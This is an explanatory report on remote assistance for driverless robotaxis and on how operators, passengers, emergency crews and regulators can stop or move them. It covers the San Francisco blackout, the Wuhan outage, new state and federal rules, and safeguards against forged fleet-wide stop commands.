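| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed | Last resort, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | No |
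| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 ms | No |

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The number of cars per assistant on the road is lower, because some cars are always charging or parked. Waymo treats the true ratio as a trade secret.

About half of the assistants are in the Philippines. They hold Philippine driving licences and learn American road rules in training. A separate team, all in the United States, handles collisions, the police and towing. Markey's office objects to the overseas staff partly because of the longer delay. The extra 100 milliseconds would matter in remote driving, but they add little to an exchange that takes seconds. The office's complaint about licences is stronger, because an assistant may have to judge what a road rule requires.

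Working conditions also vary, and no federal standard covers them. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts. Those at May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, work shifts of 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes.

All seven companies refused to say how often their cars need help. California's count of assisted stops provides some of this information, but it omits the many requests that cars resolve by themselves. Those requests still take up a place in the queue until the car resolves them.

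### How much the assistant decides

Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the word "assistance" obscures safety-critical decisions. A remote worker who doesn't operate the brakes can still determine whether the car brakes by identifying what its sensors have detected.

According to the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Passing a school bus while its sign is out is illegal because children may be crossing. Markey's office asks whether the assistant had an American licence or was looking at an outdated image, but offers no evidence for either explanation.

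The industry replies that the driving system always makes the final decision. In a letter dated two weeks before the investigators' finding, Waymo says that remote assistance is not meant for avoiding collisions in real time and that the car is designed to reject unsafe paths. Waymo also had the German testing company TÜV SÜD audit its programme in 2025. The auditors checked, among other things, that the work was assistance and not remote driving under a 2023 industry guideline. Motional says that remote help has never contributed to a crash or near miss involving its cars.

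This reply works better for some questions than others. If an assistant draws a path through a cyclist, the car's sensors detect the cyclist and the car can refuse the path. But if the car asks for help because it cannot interpret what its sensors detect, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Koopman is right about questions of the second kind, and an audit that classifies the work as assistance or driving does not measure how much depends on each answer.

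On 31 March 2026, Markey (2026) wrote to the head of the federal road-safety regulator that the industry was "in urgent need of federal oversight". That evening in Wuhan, China, Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the middle of the road. A different kind of mass stop had happened in San Francisco three months earlier.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Traffic lights went dark along major roads, police officers directed traffic, and the city's emergency department advised people to stay at home.

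Waymo's cars were already programmed to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. However, they sometimes also asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the day, explains that the company had introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, and the assistants could not keep up with the spike in requests. Some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed, which made the jams worse.

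Waymo then suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to the depots in waves. It later began sending the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that cars would have less need to request remote help at junctions where the traffic lights were out. Its account leaves out how many cars were stuck and how long they waited.

Before Waymo gave its account, Smith had considered three possible causes: the power cut had brought down the wireless networks, the cars had rejected everything the assistants suggested, or the company had managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's account suggests that the queue was overloaded. Smith had noticed this weakness across the industry, and warned that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests can cause far longer delays than a staff shortage alone would.

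Some of the robotaxis were also blocking one another. A car stuck behind another robotaxi can't move even after remote staff answer its request, so someone has to work out which car to free first. That is difficult if the software treats each car as a separate case.

Two months later, Waymo told Markey that questions were answered in seconds on average and that most resolved themselves. Those figures describe ordinary days, not a blackout, when every car faces the same question at the same time.

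### A queue, worked through

A simple calculation shows how quickly such a queue can form. The numbers are illustrative and are not Waymo's.

Suppose 800 cars are on the road, 10 assistants are on duty, and each request for help takes 30 seconds to answer. Each assistant can answer 120 requests an hour, so the group can answer 1,200. On an ordinary day, each car requests help about once every two hours. The assistants then receive about 400 requests an hour, a third of their capacity, and the cars hardly wait.

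Now the power fails, and each car needs an answer after every 5 minutes of driving. If answers came instantly, the fleet would send 9,600 questions an hour, eight times what the assistants can handle. Within five minutes, nearly 700 cars are standing still. From then on the assistants work without a pause, and the time they need to get round the whole fleet is:

800 cars ÷ 1,200 answers per hour = 2/3 of an hour = 40 minutes

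In each 40-minute cycle, a car drives for 5 minutes, waits 34.5 minutes for an assistant and gets help for half a minute. At any moment, about 100 cars are moving, 10 are getting help and 690 are waiting, many of them probably in traffic lanes.

The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Cars the assistants can answer per hour | Full cycle | Wait per cycle | Share of cars driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
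| None | 1,200 | 40 min | 34.5 min | 12.5% |
| 20 assistants | 2,400 | 20 min | 14.5 min | 25% |
| 40 assistants | 4,800 | 10 min | 4.5 min | 50% |
| A question every 10 minutes of driving | 1,200 | 40 min | 29.5 min | 25% |
| A question every 20 minutes of driving | 1,200 | 40 min | 19.5 min | 50% |
| Each answer goes to 4 cars | 4,800 | 10 min | 4.5 min | 50% |
| Each answer goes to 8 cars | 9,600 | 5.5 min | None | 91% |

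Extra staff help a great deal, but ending the queue would take 73 assistants, more than seven times the normal shift. A company cannot call in that many trained people within minutes of a power cut, and keeping them on duty every day would mean paying most of them while they had no work.

Halving the number of questions shortens each wait by only 5 minutes, because the assistants are still overloaded, but each car drives twice as far between waits. The queue disappears only when a car can drive for about 40 minutes without asking a question. Waymo's remedy of telling the cars about the power cut also works by reducing the number of questions, so its effect depends on how many it removes.

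Answering cars in groups is the most powerful change, and it suits a blackout, when many cars need help with the same problem. If one answer can serve every car approaching the same dark junction, 10 assistants may be enough. But a wrong answer would also go to every car in the group, so a mistake like the one about the school bus would send eight cars past the bus.

The company can also take cars off the road so that its assistants can keep up. Ten assistants can handle 110 cars when questions arrive as often as they did in the blackout. Zoox says it monitors its assistants' workload and offers fewer robotaxis when it is high. This works best before the cars have stopped, because a car already waiting in a junction has to leave it before it can park.

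All of these figures assume that every answer gets a car moving. If a third of the answers go to cars stuck behind other robotaxis, the assistants free only 800 cars an hour and the full cycle grows from 40 minutes to an hour. In such a jam, the order of the answers matters as much as their number, because freeing the car at the front may release several behind it. Real requests also arrive unevenly, so some cars would wait even if the assistants had spare capacity on average.

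### The Wuhan outage

Wuhan was the largest fully driverless operating area in China for Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go. From 20:57 on 31 March 2026, its cars stopped on main roads and elevated expressways, some in the fast lane with their hazard lights flashing, as TechNode (2026) reports from a police statement and witnesses. A traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more, according to Reuters (2026).

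The doors still opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic, GDN Online reports. Some were trapped for up to two hours, according to Fortune (2026).

Passengers had very different experiences of the emergency line. One told Chinese reporters that the screen showed that staff would arrive within about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the SOS button, got through within seconds, heard that there was a network fault, and left the car. *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site FintecDaily, retells this account. Another passenger pressed the button repeatedly and was cut off each time, then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix).

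The police reported no injuries, but there were collisions. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published a hundred days later, describes several rear-end crashes in which drivers could not avoid a stopped car. Internet Info Agency (2026) also reports rear-end collisions, on the main lanes of Wuhan's Third Ring expressway.

#### What caused it

The police have given the only official explanation, a preliminary one of "system failure". On 2 April, an official at the city's transport bureau said the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. By late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed any details of the cause, and in early September FintecDaily reported that Baidu still had not.

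The unofficial explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers and were programmed to stop where they were when that happened. 凤凰网 presents this as fact, and Internet Info Agency cites experts who thought a communications failure was likely. The explanation fits what customer service told the passenger and the fact that so many cars stopped at once. But it does not explain why the connection failed, or why the cars were designed to respond by stopping even in a fast lane.

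If this account is correct, more assistants would not have helped, since the cars could not reach the ones on duty. In San Francisco, the connection worked but the assistants could not keep up. A car that loses its connection can avoid blocking the road only if it can find a safer stopping place with its own sensors and computers. Waymo, Motional, Nuro and Zoox told Markey that their cars could reach a safe state without a connection.

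China has since written this principle into its rules. The June draft of its mandatory safety standard required the driving system, not remote staff, to deal with an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance, according to 凤凰网.

A mass stop also creates a second queue, of cars waiting for crews to drive out and recover them. For example, if 20 crews each needed half an hour to reach and move a car, they would take two and a half hours to clear 100 cars. The stopped cars also cause a traffic jam, which slows the crews down. In Wuhan, police officers ended up freeing passengers from the elevated roads.

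#### The freeze on permits

Baidu suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day. In April, the Chinese authorities stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles nationwide because of the fault in Baidu's cars, according to unnamed sources of Bloomberg News cited in Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Baidu and its competitors could therefore not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new trials or expand to further cities.

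The effect on those competitors is hard to measure. Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) reported in late May that leading companies, including Pony.ai and WeRide, had added hundreds of driverless cars during the year and kept their targets. *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), from the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), cites other Caixin reporting that several companies slowed their expansion after the regulators ordered safety checks.

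Some Chinese cities gradually began issuing robotaxi permits again in July, after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report. One of the first permits went to the driving-software company Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen.

Baidu's return to Wuhan has been slower. In early August, users reported that they could hail its cars again in three districts away from the busiest central areas, although in one district some waited a long time without getting a car. In November, local officials said the company was running road tests in one development zone to prepare for restoring the commercial service in stages, according to 虎嗅网.

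## Who can order a car to stop or move

The cars in Wuhan and San Francisco stopped without anyone telling them to. Passengers, operators, police officers, firefighters and regulators can also order a car to stop, but few of them can make it move again. Most stop orders pass through the automated driving system, which has to steer and brake until the car stops.

A safe stop order has to start a minimal risk manoeuvre and leave the driving system running until the manoeuvre is over. A crash in California in October 2021 shows the danger of switching the system off. A tiny rounding error caused the software in a Pony.ai test car to flag the car's location as wrong, and the driving system shut down. The car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper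 for a legislative hearing.

### The passenger

A passenger in a Waymo can tap a "pull over" button, which in effect changes the destination to a nearby place to park. At 25 mph, a car that finds a space 200 metres ahead needs about 20 seconds to reach it and stop, but finding a space on a street lined with parked cars may take minutes.

That is too slow for a sudden danger. On 4 July 2026, a Waymo carrying passengers in San Francisco drove over a lit firework. One passenger, Rose Peterson, braced herself as the firework went off, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

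A passenger may also need the car to drive away, and a stop button doesn't help with that. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports on a passenger who was helpless and in grave danger while people vandalized the car.

Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, anyone on board must be able at any time to stop the car by deactivating the automated driving, and the car must then bring itself to a minimal risk condition. California puts more weight on contact with remote staff. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a way for passengers to talk to them if the car fails. The SOS button in Baidu's cars similarly opened a call, and in Wuhan its usefulness depended on whether anyone answered.

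### The operator's remote stop

Remote staff can stop one car without affecting the rest of the fleet. An employee who learns of a problem, perhaps from a passenger or a police call, selects the car and sends a stop command. The command normally arrives in less than a second, though finding the right car and deciding to stop it will often take longer. It cannot reach a car that has lost its connection. Once the command arrives, the driving system picks a stopping place, drives there and keeps the car stopped until staff release it.

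California's motor vehicle department changed how its rules describe a remote assistant's role in stopping a car. An earlier draft said the assistant could "provide a command to achieve a minimal risk condition". In the final version, the assistant "alerts the automated driving system of the need to fallback". The department explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that companies had objected to the draft because it did not match industry standards. The new wording leaves the choice of manoeuvre to the car, but the rules require remote assistants to be able to immobilize the car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from police and fire crews.

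#### Germany's technical supervisor

Since 2021, German law has required a technical supervisor for every driverless car. This must be a natural person who can deactivate the automated driving during a trip and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch the car continuously. If the car can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it stops, suggests a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The car must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor has approved it.

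When the car signals that deactivation is necessary, the supervisor must deactivate it without delay. The car must then stop in the safest possible place and turn on its hazard lights. The supervisor must also contact the passengers and take any steps that road safety requires.

A broken radio link also counts as a reason to stop. This prevents a car from driving on when nobody can supervise it, but a network failure could stop a whole fleet at once, as may have happened in Wuhan. California instead requires a backup communications network and asks companies to describe what their cars will do if the link fails.

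### Grounding a whole fleet

An operator grounds its fleet by refusing new bookings and sending cars already on the road to a parking place or depot. Waymo did this during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 and resumed service the next evening, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025).

The California Assembly's paper includes figures for that day that Waymo's account left out. The company's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, although some cars may have stopped repeatedly. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the cars leave the streets.

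#### The gridlock of 4 July 2026

Seven months later, dozens of Waymos got stuck in the Presidio, a San Francisco park where crowds had gathered to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. More than 30 of them blocked the show's only parking area for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that the cars had struggled even before the fireworks began. By the end of the show, they were standing in traffic lanes, and city shuttle buses were trapped behind them.

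Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion". Many people in the area lost mobile phone service, and Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications cannot get help. He added that a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 cars at the same time. Some cars ran out of battery while they waited, and tow trucks had to remove them. Nobody reported an injury. The closure of the Golden Gate Bridge added to the congestion, and KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4* reports that the public also questioned the city's crowd planning. The robotaxis made the jam worse, but they were probably not its only cause.

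Ordering the cars to leave would have achieved little once the jam had formed, because they had nowhere to go and those with flat batteries could not respond to any command. Waymo's best chance to ground the fleet was several hours earlier, when it could still have refused bookings near the park and kept empty cars away.

### Police officers and firefighters at the scene

In March 2026, a gunman opened fire at a bar in central Austin, Texas. A Waymo attempting a U-turn stopped across the road and blocked ambulances on their way there. A police officer had to get in and move it, according to Bensley's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*. In late May, a robotaxi held up rescuers for more than three minutes at a gas explosion in Dallas. People died in the explosion, but this does not establish that the delay caused any of the deaths.

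The news site TechCrunch found at least six cases in which emergency crews had to take control of a Waymo and move it, according to ZURB's *NHTSA to robotaxi makers*. The officer in Austin could move the car because it still had a steering wheel.

#### California's rules for emergency crews

California passed a law on these encounters, AB 1777, in 2024, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. The text published by FindLaw gives emergency crews several ways to intervene:

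- **By telephone.** The company must staff an emergency line whenever its cars are on the road. Someone who knows what the cars are doing must answer within 30 seconds.
- **From beside the car.** A two-way voice link must connect an officer to remote staff within 30 seconds.
- **By hand.** If the car has an override system that lets a person on the spot move it, the company must give police officers and firefighters access and train them to use it.
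- **By geofence.** An emergency official can tell a company to keep its cars out of an area.

The 30-second limits cover answering the call, and the law sets no deadline for moving the car. The person who answers must be able to immobilize the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Because the list uses "or", a company could argue that any one of these abilities is enough. Under that reading, a company could comply by offering only immobilization, which would not help an ambulance stuck behind the car.

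The law does not require a car to have an override. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel, and Zoox says it does not use remote driving. If its driving system fails completely, someone has to tow or push the car. Commercial trucks of 10,001 pounds or more must have the telephone line but are exempt from the voice link and override provisions. The motor vehicle department can write separate rules for these trucks.

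The department's April 2026 regulations require each company to give emergency crews a plan that explains how to approach the car safely, tell whether it is driving itself, disconnect its power and remove it from the road. The company must update the plan every year.

#### What has to happen within two minutes

A geofence message can identify an area by a street address, a junction or coordinates, and must state how long the order will initially last. The company must "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area" within two minutes of receiving the message.

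The two-minute deadline is for sending an instruction, although people often describe it as a deadline for clearing the area. For example, CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that fleets must leave within two minutes. The department's press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), states the deadline correctly but adds that cars inside the zone must leave and no others may enter.

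The department originally proposed a stronger rule, which still appears in the January 2026 text of its testing regulations. That draft prohibited driverless cars from operating in the area until the agency that issued the message lifted the order. After objections that this went beyond AB 1777, the department limited the definition to the company's duty to issue the instruction. The department says it may still restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars violate a zone.

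A car travelling at 25 mph covers about 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so it could be more than a kilometre from a fire when the message goes out and still arrive before its company has to send it instructions. A car already inside the area needs further time to drive out, and may be unable to leave if it is stuck in traffic.

Two other conditions limit the geofence. A company has 30 business days to give an agency the information it needs to send messages, so a fire department that first asks during an emergency may have to wait about six weeks. The law also defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence". A fireworks show planned months ahead hardly fits that definition, although a traffic jam that traps ambulances might. The geofence had been in force for three days when the Waymos got stuck in the Presidio.

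#### Texas

Texas began applying its own rules in 2026. The legislature had passed the underlying law, SB 2807, in 2025, although Bensley presents the rules as a response to the incidents in Austin and Dallas. Companies now need a state licence and an emergency plan that explains how emergency crews can contact the company's support staff and remove the car from the road. People have a way to complain, and the state can restrict or withdraw the licence of a company whose cars endanger the public.

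The Texas law has no equivalent of California's 30-second and two-minute limits. It relies more on the company's plan and the threat of losing its licence. That threat may encourage a company to prepare better, but a crew stuck behind a stopped car still needs someone to answer the phone.

### The regulator

A regulator's order goes to the company, which then has to stop its cars. Until April 2026, California's motor vehicle department could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did so. In August 2023, when Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine, Cruise agreed to halve its fleet after negotiating with the department. The department withdrew Cruise's driverless permits in October, after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian.

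The new regulations let the department limit a company's fleet size, area, roads or hours, or require an employee in the car. The company can ask the department to lift a restriction by submitting data that show how it has fixed the problem.

The department can also restrict automated driving in privately owned cars through the manufacturer. Buyers must be told that they can use the automated driving only while the manufacturer holds a valid permit. The manufacturer must also prevent a private car from driving itself on public roads until it has the latest released safety updates. In practice, the manufacturer needs a way to keep the system from starting, although an owner whose car has a steering wheel could presumably still drive it manually.

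Companies must now report "vehicle immobilizations", including how long the car stood still, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether it stopped on railway tracks. But a stop counts only if the car was in an active traffic lane, could not continue by itself and needed someone to retrieve or drive it. A car that waits ten minutes for a remote assistant and then drives on does not count. Many of the 1,593 stops in the blackout would therefore probably not count.

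Cities have much less power. KQED notes that Mayor Lurie can do little to set standards for robotaxis, even in San Francisco. He asked the state to make companies prove they are ready for large crowds before they operate at major events. A member of the city's Board of Supervisors wants to fine companies whose cars obstruct emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026).

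### The federal letter and what followed

On 8 July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, the head of the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to the developers of driverless systems. The regulator had found "a clear pattern" of cars interfering with emergency crews (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

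Morrison said NHTSA would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear the developers' solutions. *Green Lights and Red Flags*, by the lawyer Fischer (2026), points out that the letter has no binding force, names no company and sets no performance standard, although The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* describes it as a demand. Morrison did warn that NHTSA would use its enforcement powers against developers that failed to deal with significant safety problems.

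On 30 July, three weeks after criticizing driverless cars that block ambulances, NHTSA opened a public consultation on its first new guidance for driverless cars since 2017. The guidance covers remote assistance and encounters with emergency crews. NHTSA also announced work on a national performance standard. In the same package, it allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 of its robotaxis, which a police officer cannot drive, each year for two years.

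Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced a bill to turn the letter's demands into law. It would require:

- a 24-hour emergency line, answered within 30 seconds
- federal geofence notices lasting up to 72 hours, with which companies must comply within two minutes
- a guide for emergency crews to each company's vehicles
- a federal rule, within two years, on how well cars must support emergency crews

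Companies that broke these rules would face civil penalties. Waymo said it supported efforts to standardize how companies work with emergency crews, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026). The bill provides no extra money to train those crews, a problem Mullin acknowledges.

### Stopping the car or clearing the road

Police and fire crews want driverless cars to get out of the way, and they want to be able to move the cars by hand when they don't. Sam Gebler, who leads San Francisco's firefighters' union, told KQED that robotaxis sometimes travel in a line, and when the first one gets confused, the rest "turn into paperweights".

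Senator Dave Cortese's bill, SB 1246, would have gone much further than California's current rules. The California Senate Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) describes the bill's requirements as of spring 2026.

| Issue | California rules since July 2026 | SB 1246 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering emergency crews | Within 30 seconds | Immediately |
| Technician at the scene | No fixed limit | Within 10 minutes |
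| Clearing an obstruction | No fixed limit | 5 minutes if the car can drive, 30 if it needs staff or a tow truck |
| Manual controls | Access required if the car has them | Required in every commercial driverless car |
| Cars per remote assistant | No fixed limit | At most 3 |
| Remote assistants | Foreign licences accepted | In the US, with a California licence |

Under the bill, a company would have paid $1,000 for each drivable car that blocked the road for more than five minutes, and $10,000 for each car that interfered with an emergency. The transportation committee approved the bill by 8 votes to 3, and the judiciary committee considered it on 21 April, when it was still a proposal. California's July rules don't include the bill's manual controls or local technicians.

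Unions, consumer groups and emergency workers supported the bill. Robotaxi companies objected most strongly to the ten-minute limit. In a letter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), they pointed out that some California highways have more than 60 miles between exits and that the average commute in Los Angeles takes nearly 32 minutes.

The highway example is a good argument against a single statewide limit. The commuting example is weaker, because a company can station technicians around a city, as ambulance services do with their crews. Shanghai's 15-minute limit suggests that a short deadline may be possible in a dense city.

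There is less evidence for the staffing requirement. It would require 1,000 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, compared with Waymo's 70. The transportation committee cites an experiment that found one assistant for every five to seven cars was ideal, but its participants monitored simulated cars, whereas Waymo's assistants only answer requests. More assistants would shorten the queue in a blackout, but they could not have moved the cars with flat batteries in the Presidio.

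Letting more people stop or move the cars has risks. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilized robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A steering wheel that any tow-truck driver can reach may also attract thieves, and an official who remotely orders a car to stop may not know that it is on a railway crossing. These risks are reasons to control access and to let the driving system choose where it stops, but they are weak reasons to leave a firefighter with no way to move a car that has already stopped.

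Another stop command would not have helped in Austin, Dallas or the Presidio. When a driverless car blocks an ambulance, manual controls and a deadline for clearing the road address the problem more directly than a faster telephone line. But Congress could prevent states from requiring manual controls. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill, would allow certain driverless cars to have none, and its spring 2026 version would override state and local laws on automated vehicles.

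## Keeping a remote stop from being hacked or misused

If a company can stop its whole fleet with one order, an intruder, a dishonest employee or a faulty program could stop it too. Robotaxi companies run routing, navigation and remote assistance for all their cars on shared cloud systems, so a single problem there can disable many cars at once, as Tech Brew points out. If someone stopped 1,000 cars in one city at rush hour, the cars would block the streets that recovery crews needed to reach them.

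In the best-known demonstration of remote car hacking, in July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of an ordinary car, a Jeep Cherokee, over a mobile network. Andy Greenberg, a Wired journalist who had agreed to the test, was driving it on a highway near St. Louis. The Jeep slowed to a crawl on a stretch with no shoulder while traffic came up behind. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles to fix the software.

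ThaiCERT's *Smart Bus Vulnerabilities Expose Risk of Remote Tracking, Control, and Surveillance* (2025) reports that two researchers in Taiwan found critical flaws both on board "smart" buses and in the platforms that manage them remotely. Attackers could have tracked the buses, controlled some of their systems or watched the passengers. A flaw in a platform is more serious than one on board because it may expose every bus the platform serves.

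### Limiting what one order can do

The first safeguard is a digital signature. The control centre signs each command with a secret key, and the car checks the signature with a matching public key before acting. The signed command should also list the cars it applies to and include an expiry time, so that cars ignore any copy sent after that time.

A signature proves which key signed the order, but the order may still be malicious or mistaken. Designers can limit the damage in several ways:

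- **Two approvals.** Two people with separate keys must approve any order that affects more than a few cars. One employee can still stop a single car immediately.
- **A cap on reach.** One order can stop only a fixed number of cars. The equipment that signs the orders should enforce the cap, so that an intruder in the dispatch software cannot lift it.
- **A staged stop.** The company first refuses new rides, then sends cars to park, and tells them to pull over at once only if the danger justifies it. It can also send the order to a few cars before the rest.
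- **A local check.** The car treats the order as a reason to begin its fallback and chooses a safe stopping place itself.

These safeguards delay a stop. Suppose a company with 4,000 cars sends a stop order to 10 of them, then makes each new batch five times as large, waiting two minutes after each batch to see whether the cars park safely. The batches are 10, 50, 250, 1,250 and the remaining 2,440 cars, so the last cars receive the order eight minutes after the first. If staff notice during the first wait that the order is a forgery, it has reached only 10 cars instead of all 4,000.

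If the order is genuine, however, the fleet drives about 12,000 extra miles at 25 mph while the batches go out. A software fault that causes one crash every 100,000 miles would have about a 12 per cent chance of causing a crash during that delay. A fault that causes one every 1,000 miles would cause about 12 crashes, so the company also needs a faster procedure for the worst cases. California's two-minute limit for geofence instructions also leaves little time for approvals, but a forged instruction to avoid a street does less harm than a forged order to stop.

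The local check does the most to reduce the harm from a forged order, because the car parks at the roadside instead of stopping in a tunnel. The check needs a time limit, or a car that never found a good space would keep driving. It also depends on the driving software, which may itself be faulty, so a separate, simpler computer should be able to stop the car if the main one fails to carry out the order.

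A car may be in use for more than 15 years, so the manufacturer must be able to replace the cryptography used to sign its commands during that time. A large enough quantum computer, for example, would break the widely used RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. The replacement has to reach the car while the old signature scheme is still secure, because the car uses the old scheme to check that the update is genuine.

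### When the car loses contact

A stop order cannot reach a car that has lost its connection, so the designer must decide in advance what the car will do. In the illustration below, the network fails for ten minutes in a city with 1,000 robotaxis travelling at 25 mph. At that moment, staff discover that one car has a dangerous fault.

| Rule when contact is lost | The 999 healthy cars | The faulty car |
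|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | All stop, many in traffic lanes | Stops at once |
| Drive on for 5 minutes, then park | All park, if they find space | Drives up to 3.4 km further |
| Drive on for 15 minutes, then park | None stop | Drives until contact returns, up to 6.7 km |
| Drive on until contact returns | None stop | Drives up to 6.7 km here, with no limit in a longer failure |

Stopping as soon as contact is lost is the worst of these rules for a city. Cars lose contact in tunnels and underground car parks, where a stopped car is especially dangerous or hard to recover. The rule also lets anyone who can interrupt the network stop the whole fleet remotely without a key. A lost connection may have stopped Baidu's cars in Wuhan.

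If a car instead keeps driving indefinitely after losing its connection, the company can no longer recall it if it is faulty. The fault and the lost connection may have the same cause. For example, someone who has tampered with a car has a reason to keep its operator from reaching it.

A grace period is the better default if the car can drive safely without help. During that time it should take no new passengers and head for a stopping place it can reach with its own sensors. A fifteen-minute limit would outlast the failure in the table, but in a two-hour failure, 1,000 cars would all be looking for somewhere to park when the limit expired. Staggering the time limits would spread them out. The simpler backup computer should run the timer, since compromised driving software could ignore it.

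### The Ruter test

Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding county, tested two electric buses to find out whether a manufacturer could interfere with its fleet. It ran the tests in an isolated environment inside a mountain, in August 2025 according to Newsday. One bus was new and made by Yutong, a Chinese company. The other was three years old and made by VDL, a Dutch company.

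Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could send software updates to its bus over a mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. This gave the manufacturer access to the control system for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable. The bus's cameras had no internet connection.

Fortune (2025) reported that the test of the buses "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off". This goes further than Ruter's own account, which describes a way a shutdown would be possible but does not describe anyone at Yutong shutting down a bus. Yutong called the findings "technically impossible", according to *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research institute. Yutong said its update system had no physical connection to steering, propulsion or braking.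 This only partly answers Ruter, because a bus cannot drive without power, even if nobody can control its brakes remotely.

The test also cannot show that Chinese buses are riskier than others. The Dutch bus could not receive remote updates, so Ruter had no European bus with the same feature for comparison.

Ruter can protect its Yutong buses fairly easily because they have only one connection to the outside world. It can cut that connection, or delay incoming signals and inspect an update before it reaches the bus. Ruter expects more integrated buses to be harder to secure.

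Britain has a simpler protection. Transport Secretary Heidi Alexander wrote on 22 May 2026 that staff install updates on Yutong buses in workshops instead of remotely (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses*, 2026). England has about 600 of these buses. The arrangement closes one remote route for attackers, but every security fix has to wait for a garage visit. A robotaxi company cannot disconnect its cars, because it needs the connection for remote assistance and the stop command.

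### Rules on cybersecurity and foreign technology

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicles in the countries that apply it. The manufacturer must have a management system for identifying risks, testing protections, and detecting and responding to attacks. An approval authority assesses this system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. Manufacturers must consider threats such as forged messages to the car and disruption of the servers it depends on. The regulation leaves the design to the manufacturer, so it does not require two approvals for a fleet-wide stop or specify what a car should do when it loses contact.

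The regulation is in force, and Britain introduced it in November 2025, according to *Buses*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Lightwood, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs, UN experts were reviewing further amendments in September 2026, including some for vehicles built in several stages. Those could matter for robotaxis, since one company may build the car and another may add the driving system.

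The manufacturer's duties continue after it stops making a model. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked the UN group in May 2026 what would happen to vehicle safety if a manufacturer shut down and could no longer fulfil them. Its cars could then go without security updates for years, even where the law would have made it liable for failing to supply them.

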